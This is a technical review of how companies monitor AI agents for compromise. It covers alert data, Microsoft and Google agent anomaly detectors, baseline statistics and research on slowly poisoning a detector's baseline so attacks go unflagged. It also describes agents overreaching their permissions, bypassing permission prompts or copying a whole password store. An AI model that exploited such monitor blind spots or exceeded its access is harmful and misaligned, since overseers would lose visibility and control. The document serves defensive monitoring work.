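A much larger data set supports the view that most of these alarms are false. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 16.9 million security alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, and their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as real risks without a compromise, and 0.02% as real attacks.

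That last figure is about 15 alerts, and none was a compromise through a company's own agent. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. The risks included agents that ran without permission prompts and one that copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file in order to read a single token.

Severity labels were a poor guide to whether an alert was a real attack. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated "critical", because a developer's agent was using an ordinary Windows program to set up its working environment. Anthropic's genuine installer for its Claude desktop application set off a ransomware rule at several companies.

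Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that most alerts can be closed without an analyst, and its figures have the same weakness as Sophos's. If investigators mistook a hijacked agent for a developer at work, the case would be counted among the 94.1%. Even so, most alerts would be harmless unless that group included a large number of missed attacks.

Fishbein also says that if suspicious commands ran on an employee's computer without the employee's knowledge, an intruder used to be the likely explanation, but now the employee's agent may have run them. In either case, an employee asked "Did you run this?" would honestly say no. The five-minute phone call that could settle the case of the invoicing agent still works, but the analyst has to ask what the employee told the agent to do.

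### Which rules to relax

Sophos concludes that some rules need tuning to allow for known agents, while others should keep firing because the action is risky whoever performs it. One rule, more than five years old, detected unusual text formatting that attackers used to lightly disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write similar commands for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already narrowed the rule. Its list of actions that defenders flag for good reason includes decrypting browser credentials and writing to the startup folder.

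The Hacker News (2026) describes how a company could tune its execution rules to exempt activity if the parent process is a known agent, if the activity happens in the agent's working folder, or if the download comes from a reputable source. The company would keep the credential rules for everyone, and could use central settings to stop employees from switching off Claude Code's permission prompts.

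An exemption of this kind also covers an attacker who acts through the agent. On 24 March 2026, Claude Code, running without permission prompts on a Mac belonging to a customer of the security company SentinelOne, updated the popular Python package LiteLLM. Hours earlier, attackers had released two malicious versions using the maintainer's stolen publishing credentials. SentinelOne reports that its software detected Python decoding and running hidden code, and killed the process. Its detection rule applied whether a person, a build system or an agent had installed the package.

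All three exemptions could have failed here. The parent process was a genuine copy of Claude Code, the package came through the maintainer's real publishing account, and agents often install packages in their working folders. SentinelOne's account is promotional, but however good its product is, any rule that exempted Claude Code's child processes would have exempted this one.

Keeping the credential rules in force would have helped only partly. The hidden code was meant to collect cloud credentials, application secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. A program reading a cloud key from an ordinary file would not trigger a rule about decrypting browser logins. Separating execution rules from credential rules, as Sophos does, is still sensible, but a company that relaxes its execution rules then depends on its credential rules to cover every place where it keeps secrets.

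Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in which even a careful reconstruction did not show whether the activity was legitimate. Claude Code's child processes on a Mac opened a tunnel that made a local application reachable from the internet, logged in to an application at a public tunnel address, and fetched spending figures. They also installed startup items to keep the connection alive, with a check every minute. A developer might have asked for this to see a dashboard from home, or an intruder might have done it to keep access. Elastic advises analysts to record both explanations and not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor is in the process tree.

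### Looking at the request

Canale and Soulis explain why more rules of the same type won't solve the problem. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but differ in identity, for example because one talks to an AI service and the other to an ordinary website. A detector that looks only at behaviour must classify both the same way. In a small test on one workstation, two such rules flagged every harmless twin. Adding the identity of the remote service stopped these false alarms, but the test aimed to find unapproved agents, not attackers. A hijacked agent has the same identity as an honest one and talks to the same AI service.

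The user's request can still differ. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber that reads the agents' own logs every hour and links each tool call to the prompt that led to it. If the user asked for a ticket summary but the agent read login keys and contacted a website, the mismatch is visible. Ordinary endpoint software would record the file access and the connection, but not the request.

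The system covers more than 7,200 computers, and its alerts are far more often real than those in Intezer's data. Uber's analysts judged 34% of them true and 49% false. The remaining 17% were correct but not malicious, mostly triggered by the company's own security testers. The most frequent true alerts involved exposed credentials, which employees had often shared by accident, so the 34% is not a rate of attacks. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, the system raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. It caught 28 of 42 attacks, but only one of the five that involved abuse of permissions.

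A company can also reduce the overlap by limiting what agents can access. Fishbein recommends running them in a container or virtual machine, which keeps them away from the user's credentials and separates their activity from the user's. An attempt to decrypt saved logins would be much harder to explain as routine work in an environment that has none. But isolation can also hide agents from monitoring. Canale and Soulis's detector, which runs on Windows itself, missed agents inside the Linux environment that Windows offers to developers, so a company that isolates its agents has to run monitoring inside the isolated environment.

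## How Microsoft and Google watch agents for unusual behaviour

Uber built its own monitor, but most companies will use whatever comes with the platform their agents run on. Microsoft and Google both now offer monitors. Microsoft's analyses an agent's sign-ins, while Google's analyses what happens inside the agent's sessions, so legitimate growth causes different problems for each.

### Microsoft's six detections

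People and programs use Microsoft Entra ID to sign in to Microsoft's cloud and many other applications. Its ID Protection feature covers agents that have an identity on the Entra Agent ID platform. Microsoft says the system sets a baseline for an agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when it detects suspicious behaviour. Six kinds of event can count against an agent. Microsoft describes what most of them might reveal about an attacker, but an agent whose role has expanded can also trigger some of them.

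| Detection | What triggers it | Would role expansion trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | Usually |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Usually, if the growth is fast |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources it has no authorisation for | Sometimes |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whose account is at risk | Only indirectly |
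| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | Only if the administrator is wrong |
| Entra threat intelligence | The agent's activity fits known attack patterns | Probably rarely |

The first two would probably flag the invoicing agent several times. The mailbox, the supplier register and the payment platform were each new to it, and its calls doubled every two or three weeks. Its sign-ins would probably have risen too, though the two counts needn't match, because an agent can make many calls after a single sign-in.

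A legitimate new task can cause failed attempts if the team assigns it before granting the permissions it needs. If the finance team tells the agent on Monday to chase late payers, but the portal doesn't grant it mailbox access until Tuesday, Monday's attempts fail. An agent that overreaches on its own would probably trigger this detection more often, because it tries things nobody has set up permissions for. A thief who stays within the agent's existing permissions, as the one at Cloudflare apparently did, wouldn't trigger it.

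An agent that works on behalf of employees also takes on their risk. Suppose Entra has flagged 1% of employees. An agent that serves ten of them has about a 10% chance of serving at least one flagged user, and an agent that serves 100 has a 63% chance. A popular agent can therefore become risky without any change in what it does for each person.

The remaining two detections are harder to assess. An administrator's confirmation records a conclusion somebody has already reached, so it adds no new evidence. Microsoft doesn't publish the attack patterns behind its threat intelligence, and the Sophos data show that harmless agents can match patterns defenders wrote to catch intruders.

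None of the six detections, as Microsoft describes them, checks whether an agent is connecting from a new network address, which was the clearest sign in the Drift break-in. The threat-intelligence detection may cover addresses Microsoft already knows to be malicious, but it would then miss an address with no bad history. The monitoring looks for anomalies in Entra itself, so if the invoicing agent changes a supplier's bank details and prepares a payment to the new account, the sign-in record shows only an agent signing in to systems it uses every day.

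### From a risk level to a block

All six detections are offline, so the analysis happens after the sign-in. A block can therefore stop later sign-ins but not the one that raised the alert. Microsoft doesn't say how long the analysis takes for agents. The export from Cloudflare's Salesforce account took less than four minutes, so even a short delay could matter.

Each detection contributes to a risk level of low, medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*. Another Entra feature, Conditional Access, applies the company's rules whenever an agent requests a token. A Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agents, and a company can add its own to block medium-risk agents. If no policy is active, a flagged agent can keep its access indefinitely.

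Such a policy can use only the risk level as a condition, so it can't distinguish an agent whose activity matches a known attack from one that has started using a new system if both have the same level. Microsoft doesn't publish how it combines the detections. If several detections raise the level together, an agent whose role expands could easily be blocked, because one new duty can produce an unfamiliar resource, some failed attempts and a sign-in spike in the same week. These alerts share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent alerts would be.

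Some agents also have an "agent user", a second kind of identity with its own access to mailboxes, calendars and Teams. A policy for agent identities doesn't cover agent users, so Microsoft tells companies to create a parallel policy for them. Without it, a compromised agent user could keep sending messages as a trusted colleague.

Microsoft rates the effect on users as low and writes that "legitimate agents are unaffected". It publishes no false-positive rate, and its interface lets administrators report false positives. Microsoft recommends starting in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but lets the agent continue. For a company whose agents are growing quickly, this trial is the best available way to learn how often the policy would block a legitimate agent. False alerts in the same service locked human users out of their accounts in April 2025.

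An administrator who investigates a flagged agent can confirm the compromise, which sets the risk to high and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. The administrator can also disable the agent, which prevents all its sign-ins. If the alert was a false positive, the administrator can select "Confirm safe" so that the system avoids flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" is for cases where the risk is no longer relevant, or where the detection was correct but the activity turned out to be benign. The system then continues to flag similar activity.

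"Dismiss risk" is the better choice for the invoicing agent's new mailbox. The detection was correct, since the agent didn't usually use that mailbox, and the analyst will want another alert when the agent moves into the next unfamiliar system. The drawback is that any agent whose team keeps adding duties will keep triggering alerts. "Confirm safe" would reduce them, but if an analyst chose it because of a forged change record, the thief's next steps could also become less likely to raise an alert.

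The details of a flagged agent include its sponsors, the people who oversee it, if they have been specified. An analyst should phone them about an alert, so each alert takes longer to resolve if the company has left the field empty. Microsoft keeps detections for up to 90 days. An agent that grows by 5% a week nearly doubles its activity in that time, and a company that wants to review growth over a longer period has to export the data to its own storage.

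### Fixed and rolling baselines

Microsoft doesn't publish its algorithm, so a generic example is an easier way to show how a baseline handles slow growth. Suppose an agent has long averaged 200 sign-ins a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and its sign-ins then grow by 5% a week. Once a week, a monitor calculates the average daily count and raises an alert if that average is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The example ignores random variation.

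A fixed baseline stays at 200, so the limit stays at 260. The agent reaches 255 sign-ins a day in week five and 268 in week six, which triggers the first alert. Alerts then come every week until somebody resets the baseline. Resetting it accepts all the growth so far as normal, including any that a thief caused.

A rolling baseline uses only recent history, so a legitimate agent that has settled into a larger role stops triggering alerts without anyone having to reset the baseline.

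With a rolling baseline of the previous four weeks, the average rises as the agent's sign-ins increase. If this week's count is $x$, the counts of the previous four weeks were $x/1.05$, $x/1.05^2$, $x/1.05^3$ and $x/1.05^4$, and their average is about $0.886x$. This week's count is therefore about 13% above the baseline, however long the growth continues. If the standard deviation remains at a tenth of the average, as it was at the start, 13% is only 1.3 standard deviations, so the monitor never raises an alert. After a year, the agent makes about 2,500 sign-ins a day, more than 12 times as many as at the start.

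This result depends on how the monitor sets the standard deviation. If the standard deviation stays at 20 while the average rises, a gap of 13% becomes large enough to trigger an alert in week 20, at about 530 sign-ins a day. But if the monitor recalculates the standard deviation from the same four weeks, the climb increases it. The count then never gets more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the baseline, so again there is no alert.

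If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, steady growth of more than about 11% a week triggers an alert. The invoicing agent's calls grew from 200 to 1,600 a day in seven weeks, or about 35% a week, which would have triggered an alert with either baseline.

A sudden jump also triggers alerts, but only for a while. If the agent doubles from 200 to 400 sign-ins a day and stays there, the limit rises from 260 in the first week to 325 in the second, 390 in the third and 455 in the fourth. The alerts stop after three weeks, even if nobody has investigated them, and the new level counts as normal whether a clerk's departure or a stolen token caused the jump. An attacker could also deliberately distort a rolling baseline.

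### Adding up small deviations

A method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, detects slow changes better because it remembers earlier deviations. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the average daily count in week $t$, $\mu$ is the baseline average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The monitor subtracts a small allowance $k$ each week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The total $S_t$ starts at zero and can't fall below it. The monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

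With $\mu = 200$, $\sigma = 20$, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the same agent produces these figures:

| Week | Sign-ins a day | Standard deviations above the fixed baseline | Standard deviations above the rolling baseline | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 221 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 232 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 243 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 255 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
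| 6 | 268 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 8.4 |

CUSUM raises the alert in week five, one week before the simple three-deviation limit. Its advantage is greater when growth is slower. At 1% a week, CUSUM takes 15 weeks and the simple limit takes 27. CUSUM can work even with the rolling baseline. The weekly excess of 1.3 standard deviations is too small to cross the three-deviation limit, but CUSUM subtracts its allowance and adds the remaining 0.8 to a running total each week, which passes the threshold of 5 in week nine.

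CUSUM uses only counts, so it raises the same alert in the same week for the thief as for the finance team. The likelihood ratio between attack and honest growth is still 1. Earlier detection gives the analyst more time but no evidence about the cause.

CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the last week in which the total was zero. Here, that is week one. An analyst can search for a change record from around that date, or ask the sponsor what happened then. This is more useful than asking why the agent exceeded its limit in week six, when nothing in particular may have happened.

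### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection examines the content of an agent's work as well as its volume. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it was in private preview in September 2026, so companies had to apply for access. The system reads the agent's logs and traces, which must include what users asked and what the agent answered. It can therefore compare what the agent did with what somebody requested, which isn't possible with Entra's sign-in record.

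Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models first scan all the traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then checks those sessions for threats and generates an explanation of the result. The third layer examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters. The analysis runs outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but findings arrive after the agent has acted.

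Google's example is an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Every call may succeed without breaking any explicit policy, but the overall pattern can be unusual, which is a reason for the first layer to pass the session on.

The language model can then read the conversation. If the user wrote that the warehouse was doing its annual stocktake, the repeated calls make sense. But someone copying the catalogue for a competitor could make the same request, and the model may not be able to tell from the conversation whether this user should have the whole catalogue, because that depends on the company's rules. Google is developing custom detectors that would let companies describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine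 those descriptions with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic.

Several of the built-in detectors are relevant to drift. One looks for abuse of identity and privileges, such as when somebody tricks an agent into using its authority on their behalf. Another looks for "rogue agents" that abandon their declared role or deviate from their system instructions, the standing text that defines the agent's job. This check could handle role expansion well if the finance team updates the instructions whenever it adds a duty. If the team only asks for extra work in conversation, legitimate growth can look like a departure from the role. If an intruder can edit the instructions, the declared role is as unreliable as a forged change record.

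Google offers a second service to detect more conventional attacks. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes checks for malicious programs, attack tools and reverse shells, which are connections that give an outsider a command line on the agent's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* also lists a check for connections to known bad IP addresses. That check would miss a thief who, as in the Drift case, used a stolen token while connecting from an address not known to be bad.

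### Sessions the language model never reads

The first layer keeps costs down, because running a language model on every session would be expensive. It also limits how many attacks the later layers can catch. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which are attacks, and the first layer flags 300 sessions, including six of the attacks. The language model can then catch at most six. If it detects 90% of those six, the system catches 5.4 attacks a day on average.

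The company could make the first layer more sensitive. If that layer flagged 1,500 sessions, including nine attacks, the system would catch 8.1 attacks on average, but the language model would have to read five times as much. If the model mistook 1% of the harmless sessions it read for attacks, false alarms would rise from about three a day to 15, and precision would fall from about 65% to 35%.

A statistical layer is most likely to miss attacks whose numbers look ordinary. The thief at Cloudflare exported the support cases in one bulk job, whereas Google's inventory agent needs a long series of calls. The invoicing agent needs three permitted calls to prepare a payment to a stranger's account. A language model might well connect the changed bank account, the reopened invoice and the new payment, but only if the first layer flags such a short session. Google doesn't publish which features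 its first layer uses.

For the first layer of Uber's monitor, Li and colleagues instead use a lightweight language-model prompt that escalates a session whenever there is doubt. Its warning signs include changes in role or privilege, so it probably escalates many legitimate expansions of an agent's role or privileges. To clear these, the second layer can look up the company's policies and inspect a tool's source code. This is slower than a statistical test, but it takes into account more than the size of the expansion.

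Google has published error rates for Token Misuse, one of its detectors. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the detector, which looks for users who run up costs by making an agent produce unnecessary text. Tokens here are the small pieces of text that AI providers charge for, not the tokens that agents sign in with. The detector first looks for signs such as a sharp rise in token use, and Google's Gemini model then reads the suspicious sessions. It runs about two minutes behind the conversation.

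Google tested the detector on simulated reviews of legal documents, some of which involved demanding but legitimate work. Adding the detector raised the share of misuse sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding work. This is encouraging because the test required separating heavy honest use from abuse. But the absence of additional false alarms does not establish the false-positive rate, and a user who requests endless rewrites is easier to recognise from the text than a thief who makes plausible requests. Google has published no comparable figures for its detectors of privilege abuse or rogue agents, and Microsoft has published none for any of its six detections.

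### A climb spread over many sessions

Google judges agents' behaviour session by session. Each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that "this session contains a true anomaly". Suppose the invoicing agent handles one invoice per session. As its work grows from 200 to 1,600 invoices a day, the number of sessions rises eightfold, but each one looks the same as before, so a reviewer who reads any one of them would be right to find nothing wrong. Google's first layer also analyses trends in telemetry, so it may detect the rise in volume, but the language model still needs a particular session to examine.

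The poisoned refund rule that Chu describes could escape detection in a similar way, because the agent saves the rule in one session and acts on it in another.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes this failure within a single conversation. Each message scores below the alarm threshold when a filter examines it alone, but a risk score that accounts for earlier messages exceeds its own threshold. The same reasoning applies to a series of sessions over several weeks.

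One of their signals measures how far a conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. An equivalent for agents would measure how far each has moved from its original duties. It would detect the invoicing agent's gain in privileges, but the result would be the same whether the finance team or the thief had expanded the agent's role. Like a fixed baseline, it needs an authorised update whenever the job changes.

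Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in an existing set of test conversations. Every attack in it had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program could separate them perfectly by counting messages. A test of drift monitors could easily have the same flaw if only the attacked agents grow. In their own benchmark, Mishra and colleagues matched the harmless conversations to the attacks in topic and length. A fair test for agents would include pairs with the same growth curve, one from an attacker and one from a busy team.

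### Comparing an old window with a recent one

*MCPShield*, a monitor proposed in February 2026, looks for this kind of gradual change across calls. It watches the outside servers that provide an agent with tools, not the agent's own account. By default, it treats the first five calls to a server as the baseline. After that, every three calls, a language model compares a recent window of calls with the baseline and scores the drift. If the score is high enough, the monitor rejects the server.

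Because the old window is fixed, comparing against it can reveal a slow climb that a rolling baseline could miss. To avoid flagging every change, the monitor's prompt states that new domains and tools can be benign, and reserves high scores for cases where a server's behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The model can cite 11 signals, including a new domain, the reading of a sensitive file and a request for an API key.

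This is closer to what an analyst of the invoicing agent needs, because it compares behaviour with a stated purpose. However, the server supplies the description, and the researchers assume that an attacker may control the server. If both the description and the behaviour change, they can still match. A company that adapted the method to its own agents would have to keep the list of duties where neither the agent nor an intruder using its identity could edit it.

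In tests with servers that behaved well at first and turned malicious later, the full system stopped between 79% and 98% of the attacks on average, depending on the language model. Comparing the windows accounted for only 1 to 27 percentage points of this. Trial calls before the agent used the server and checks while the tool ran caught most of the rest. The comparison added nothing in the other five groups of attacks.

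The false alarms varied even more. The whole system wrongly flagged an average of 2.4% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. Nearly all the minimum and maximum rates are multiples of one seventeenth, so the tests probably used about 17 harmless servers, and the exact figures are uncertain. Still, every model was given the same prompts, including the warning that changes can be benign, so whether the warning works seems to depend heavily on the model.

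### Agents with no history

An agent also has to exist long enough to have a baseline. Some agents start up for a single task and disappear a few minutes later, so every resource they access is unfamiliar and they have no usual number of sign-ins.

A short history isn't much better, because a standard deviation calculated from a few days is unreliable. If daily counts follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm on about one day in 740. With only five days of history, the monitor would need a limit of about seven standard deviations to keep false alarms equally rare. For an agent with an apparent average of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, the limit would be about 345 instead of 260. With two days of history, the limit would be nearly 300 standard deviations, too high to be useful.

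This limitation differs between products. MCPShield's comparison can't begin until a server has received more than five calls, although its earlier checks still apply. Google can enrol an agent only after it has produced telemetry, and somebody must then switch on the analysis. If a company creates a separate agent for each task, an agent may finish before anyone can do this. Agents that don't meet Google's technical requirements don't appear in the list, so their absence from the findings isn't evidence that they are safe.

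Microsoft describes unfamiliar resources and sign-in spikes relative to what the agent usually does, so both detections need a record of its past behaviour. The other four could in principle work from the first sign-in. For example, a new agent's failed attempt to reach a forbidden resource could be detected without any such record.

A company could also pool the histories of similar agents. Suppose 500 invoice agents each run for ten minutes and sign in three times. Each agent's history is too short to be useful alone, but the combined records show that invoice agents use the ledger and the mailbox and never the payroll system. An invoice agent that contacts payroll would then stand out on its first call to that system. Entra lets companies create agent identities from a common template, called a blueprint, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it calculates baselines for a whole blueprint.

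Role expansion causes a separate problem for pooling. If the finance team changes the template so that invoice agents also handle payroll, all 500 will contact the new system on the same day. A monitor that compares the agents with each other that day will flag nothing, while one that compares them with last month's agents will raise 500 alerts for one decision. Grouping the alerts by template would let an analyst resolve them with one call to whoever maintains it. This would also help if an intruder had changed the template, provided the maintainer could confirm they hadn't made the change.

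## Experiments on shifting a detector's idea of normal

A rolling baseline learns from an agent's recent behaviour, which usually nobody has checked. An attacker who stays just within the limits can therefore shift them, and later do something that would have triggered an alert at the start. Researchers call this poisoning, which means feeding a learning system data that makes it learn the wrong thing.

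The best-known experiments date from 2008 to 2020 and use network traffic, web requests and other data streams. None involves an AI agent, but their mathematics applies to any monitor that averages recent behaviour.

### Why a baseline has to forget

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest detectors that learn as they run. It averages past data points to get a centre and flags any new point further from the centre than a fixed distance, the radius. For the invoicing agent, the centre might be 200 calls a day and the radius 60. The detector adds each accepted point to its average, so the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov measure this movement in radii, so a shift of one radius here means 60 calls a day.

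How easily an attacker can move the centre depends on how much the detector remembers. If it keeps every point it has ever seen, each new point counts for less than the last. A detector that starts with $n$ points and then receives $i$ points from an attacker moves by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii. If it keeps only a fixed number of points, $n$, and drops an old one for each new one, the attacker can move it by $i/n$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs this many points:

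| Shift of the centre | Detector that remembers everything | Detector with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Averaging over the agent's full history is much safer, but it makes the detector nearly useless for an agent whose job changes. Suppose the invoicing agent makes 200 calls a day for a year, then doubles to 400 because the team gave it more work. Even if the detector includes flagged days in its average, the company would have to ignore daily alerts about this approved change for 852 days, until the average reaches 340 and 400 calls no longer trigger an alert.

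Kloft and Laskov also tested whether changing the rule for which old data point to drop would help. When the detector dropped the oldest point or a random one, the attacker made the same steady progress. Dropping the old point most similar to the new one preserves the variety in the data, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of points the attacker supplied.

### ANTIDOTE: poisoning a network monitor week by week

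*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect on a detector that other researchers had developed for large networks. It used traffic recorded every five minutes on Abilene, a research network with 12 sites across the United States. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so principal component analysis can describe most of the variation with a few patterns, in this case four. The detector raises an alarm when these patterns leave too much of the traffic unexplained.

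Each week, the detector relearned its patterns from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. In the experiments, an attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic across the network without setting off an alarm. The attacker first sent extra traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. After extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10% for one week, it missed 28%. The researchers then spread the poisoning over several weeks, a method they called Boiling Frog. When the volume on those links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

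Removing flagged traffic before retraining didn't prevent this. On the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week and trained on the rest. On the 15%-a-week schedule, it rejected much more at first, but after a month its model of normal traffic had shifted so far that the rejection rate fell to the same level. In the one-week tests, false alarms also fell as the poisoning increased, so a security team that judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

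The results over several weeks come from simulated traffic. The researchers had six months of real data, but it changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They instead generated traffic with no lasting changes between weeks, which should have been easy for the detector. The experiment therefore shows how far an attacker can move a baseline when normal traffic is stable. The researchers note that when traffic changes, a learner cannot distinguish benign drift from poisoning. A company with growing agents has a harder problem, because legitimate growth also causes alerts and can hide the poisoning.

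In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found that making the model more detailed, by using more than four patterns, gave no useful protection.

### What robust statistics can fix

*ANTIDOTE* is named after its defence, which replaces statistics that a few extreme values can distort. Suppose an agent makes 195, 198, 200, 202 and 205 calls on five days. The mean and the median are both 200, and the standard deviation is about 4. If an attacker raises the last day's count to 1,000, the mean rises to 359 and the standard deviation to 358, while the median stays at 200. The median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median, stays at 2.

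Rubinstein and colleagues built a version of the network detector that looks for patterns with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance, and they set its alarm threshold from medians. They report that the new detector performed about as well as the old one on clean data and far better on poisoned data. A later account of the work, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), also reports a significantly lower false-positive rate under poisoning.

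An attacker who supplies more than half of the data can move the median anywhere. The median also offers little protection against a steady increase, where no single value is extreme. For the agent in the previous section that grows by 5% a week, the average of the previous four weeks is 0.886 times this week's count and the median is 0.885 times, so a monitor that switched from the average to the median would not raise an alert any sooner.

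### How the attacker's share limits the damage

The attacker in the table above supplied every new point. Kloft and Laskov's main result covers an attacker who supplies only a fraction $v$ of the new points, while the rest are legitimate.

An accepted point can be at most one radius from the current centre, so the attacker's points pull the centre outward by at most one radius' worth each time. Honest points pull it back towards its starting position, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If $D$ is the expected displacement in radii and $n$ is the size of the window, one new point changes it to

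$$D_{\text{new}} = D + \frac{v}{n} - \frac{(1-v)D}{n}$$

The centre stops moving when the two forces balance, which happens when $v = (1-v)D$. The expected displacement therefore never exceeds

$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

however long the attack continues. To see what this means in calls, suppose a company pools the daily counts of many similar invoicing agents, so that each agent contributes one point a day. The centre is again 200 and the radius 60, and an attacker controls a fraction $v$ of the agents.

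| Attacker's share of the data, $v$ | Limit in radii | Limit in calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 540 |
| 1 | none | none |

An attacker with 5% of the data can shift the average by at most three calls a day, even after years. This is a much stronger guarantee than remembering everything, which only slows the attacker down.

The result assumes that the window has a fixed size and that the average of the honest data never changes. The basic version also assumes that the detector learns from every honest point, however far the centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial. That last assumption makes the figure of 9 radii doubtful. Honest points lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved more than two radii, all of them are outside the detector's limit. If the detector then does not learn from them, nothing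 pulls the centre back and the attacker can move it as far as they like.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard. If the detector flags more than a set share of honest points, it returns to an earlier safe state and temporarily stops learning. With that share set at 0.5%, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the data rises only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The safeguard works because a detector that has moved towards the attacker starts to flag honest behaviour.

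The experiments tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and on attacks from 20 known families. To get an attack accepted, an attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the family. For one attack, the formula predicted a threshold of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which is consistent with the prediction.

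Those shares are small because the attacks were already close to normal. The most distant one was only 0.18 radii outside the limit. Likewise, a shift of even 0.05 radii is enough if an attacker needs an agent to make only a slightly unusual call. A payment to a changed bank account might not be unusual at all by the measures the detector uses.

### One stolen identity

The formula gives a strong guarantee when an attacker supplies a small part of pooled data, but none when a monitor builds a separate baseline for each identity and the attacker has stolen the identity being monitored. Kloft and Laskov don't discuss this consequence for agents.

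In the second version of the invoicing story, the agent keeps making its 200 honest calls a day while the thief adds more under the same account. If the monitor learns from individual calls, the thief's share is half in week three and 87.5% in week eight, when the thief makes 1,400 of the 1,600 daily calls. The formula gives limits of one radius for week three and seven for week eight. If the monitor learns from daily totals, as many do, every total includes the thief's calls. No separate honest points pull the baseline back, so $v$ is effectively 1.

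The safeguard based on false alarms fails too. It needs honest data that the shifted detector would wrongly flag, and there may be none here. Even if there is some, somebody has to know that the flagged points were honest. Kloft and Laskov kept a separate set of harmless requests for this purpose. A company would need similar records of work it knows its agent did for the team.

Legitimate role expansion also breaks the assumption that the honest average stays the same. When the finance team gives the agent a mailbox, the honest data moves towards a new centre, and the theorem doesn't bound how much further an attacker could push it. The guarantee is therefore weakest during an expansion, when an attacker can hide most easily.

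### Valid and adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tried to build a detector that responds to real changes in the data and ignores changes faked by an attacker. They work with classifiers, programs that sort incoming data into categories and have to relearn when the data changes. Valid drift is a real change in the source of the data. Adversarial drift is false data that an attacker inserts to make the classifier adapt when it shouldn't, or to stop it from adapting when it should.

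They distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the false points are unrelated, such as ordinary records with the wrong label. In a concept-based attack, they form a coherent group that looks like a real new pattern. An outlier filter can catch some instance-based attacks, but concept-based attacks get past it because their points are consistent with each other. A thief who uses the invoicing agent's account to act out a believable new job is closer to a concept-based attack.

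The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent data and tries to reconstruct each new batch from it. If the reconstruction errors stop following their earlier trend, the detector signals drift and the classifier relearns. Two additions protect the detector's own learning. One reduces the influence of extreme points, and the other models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

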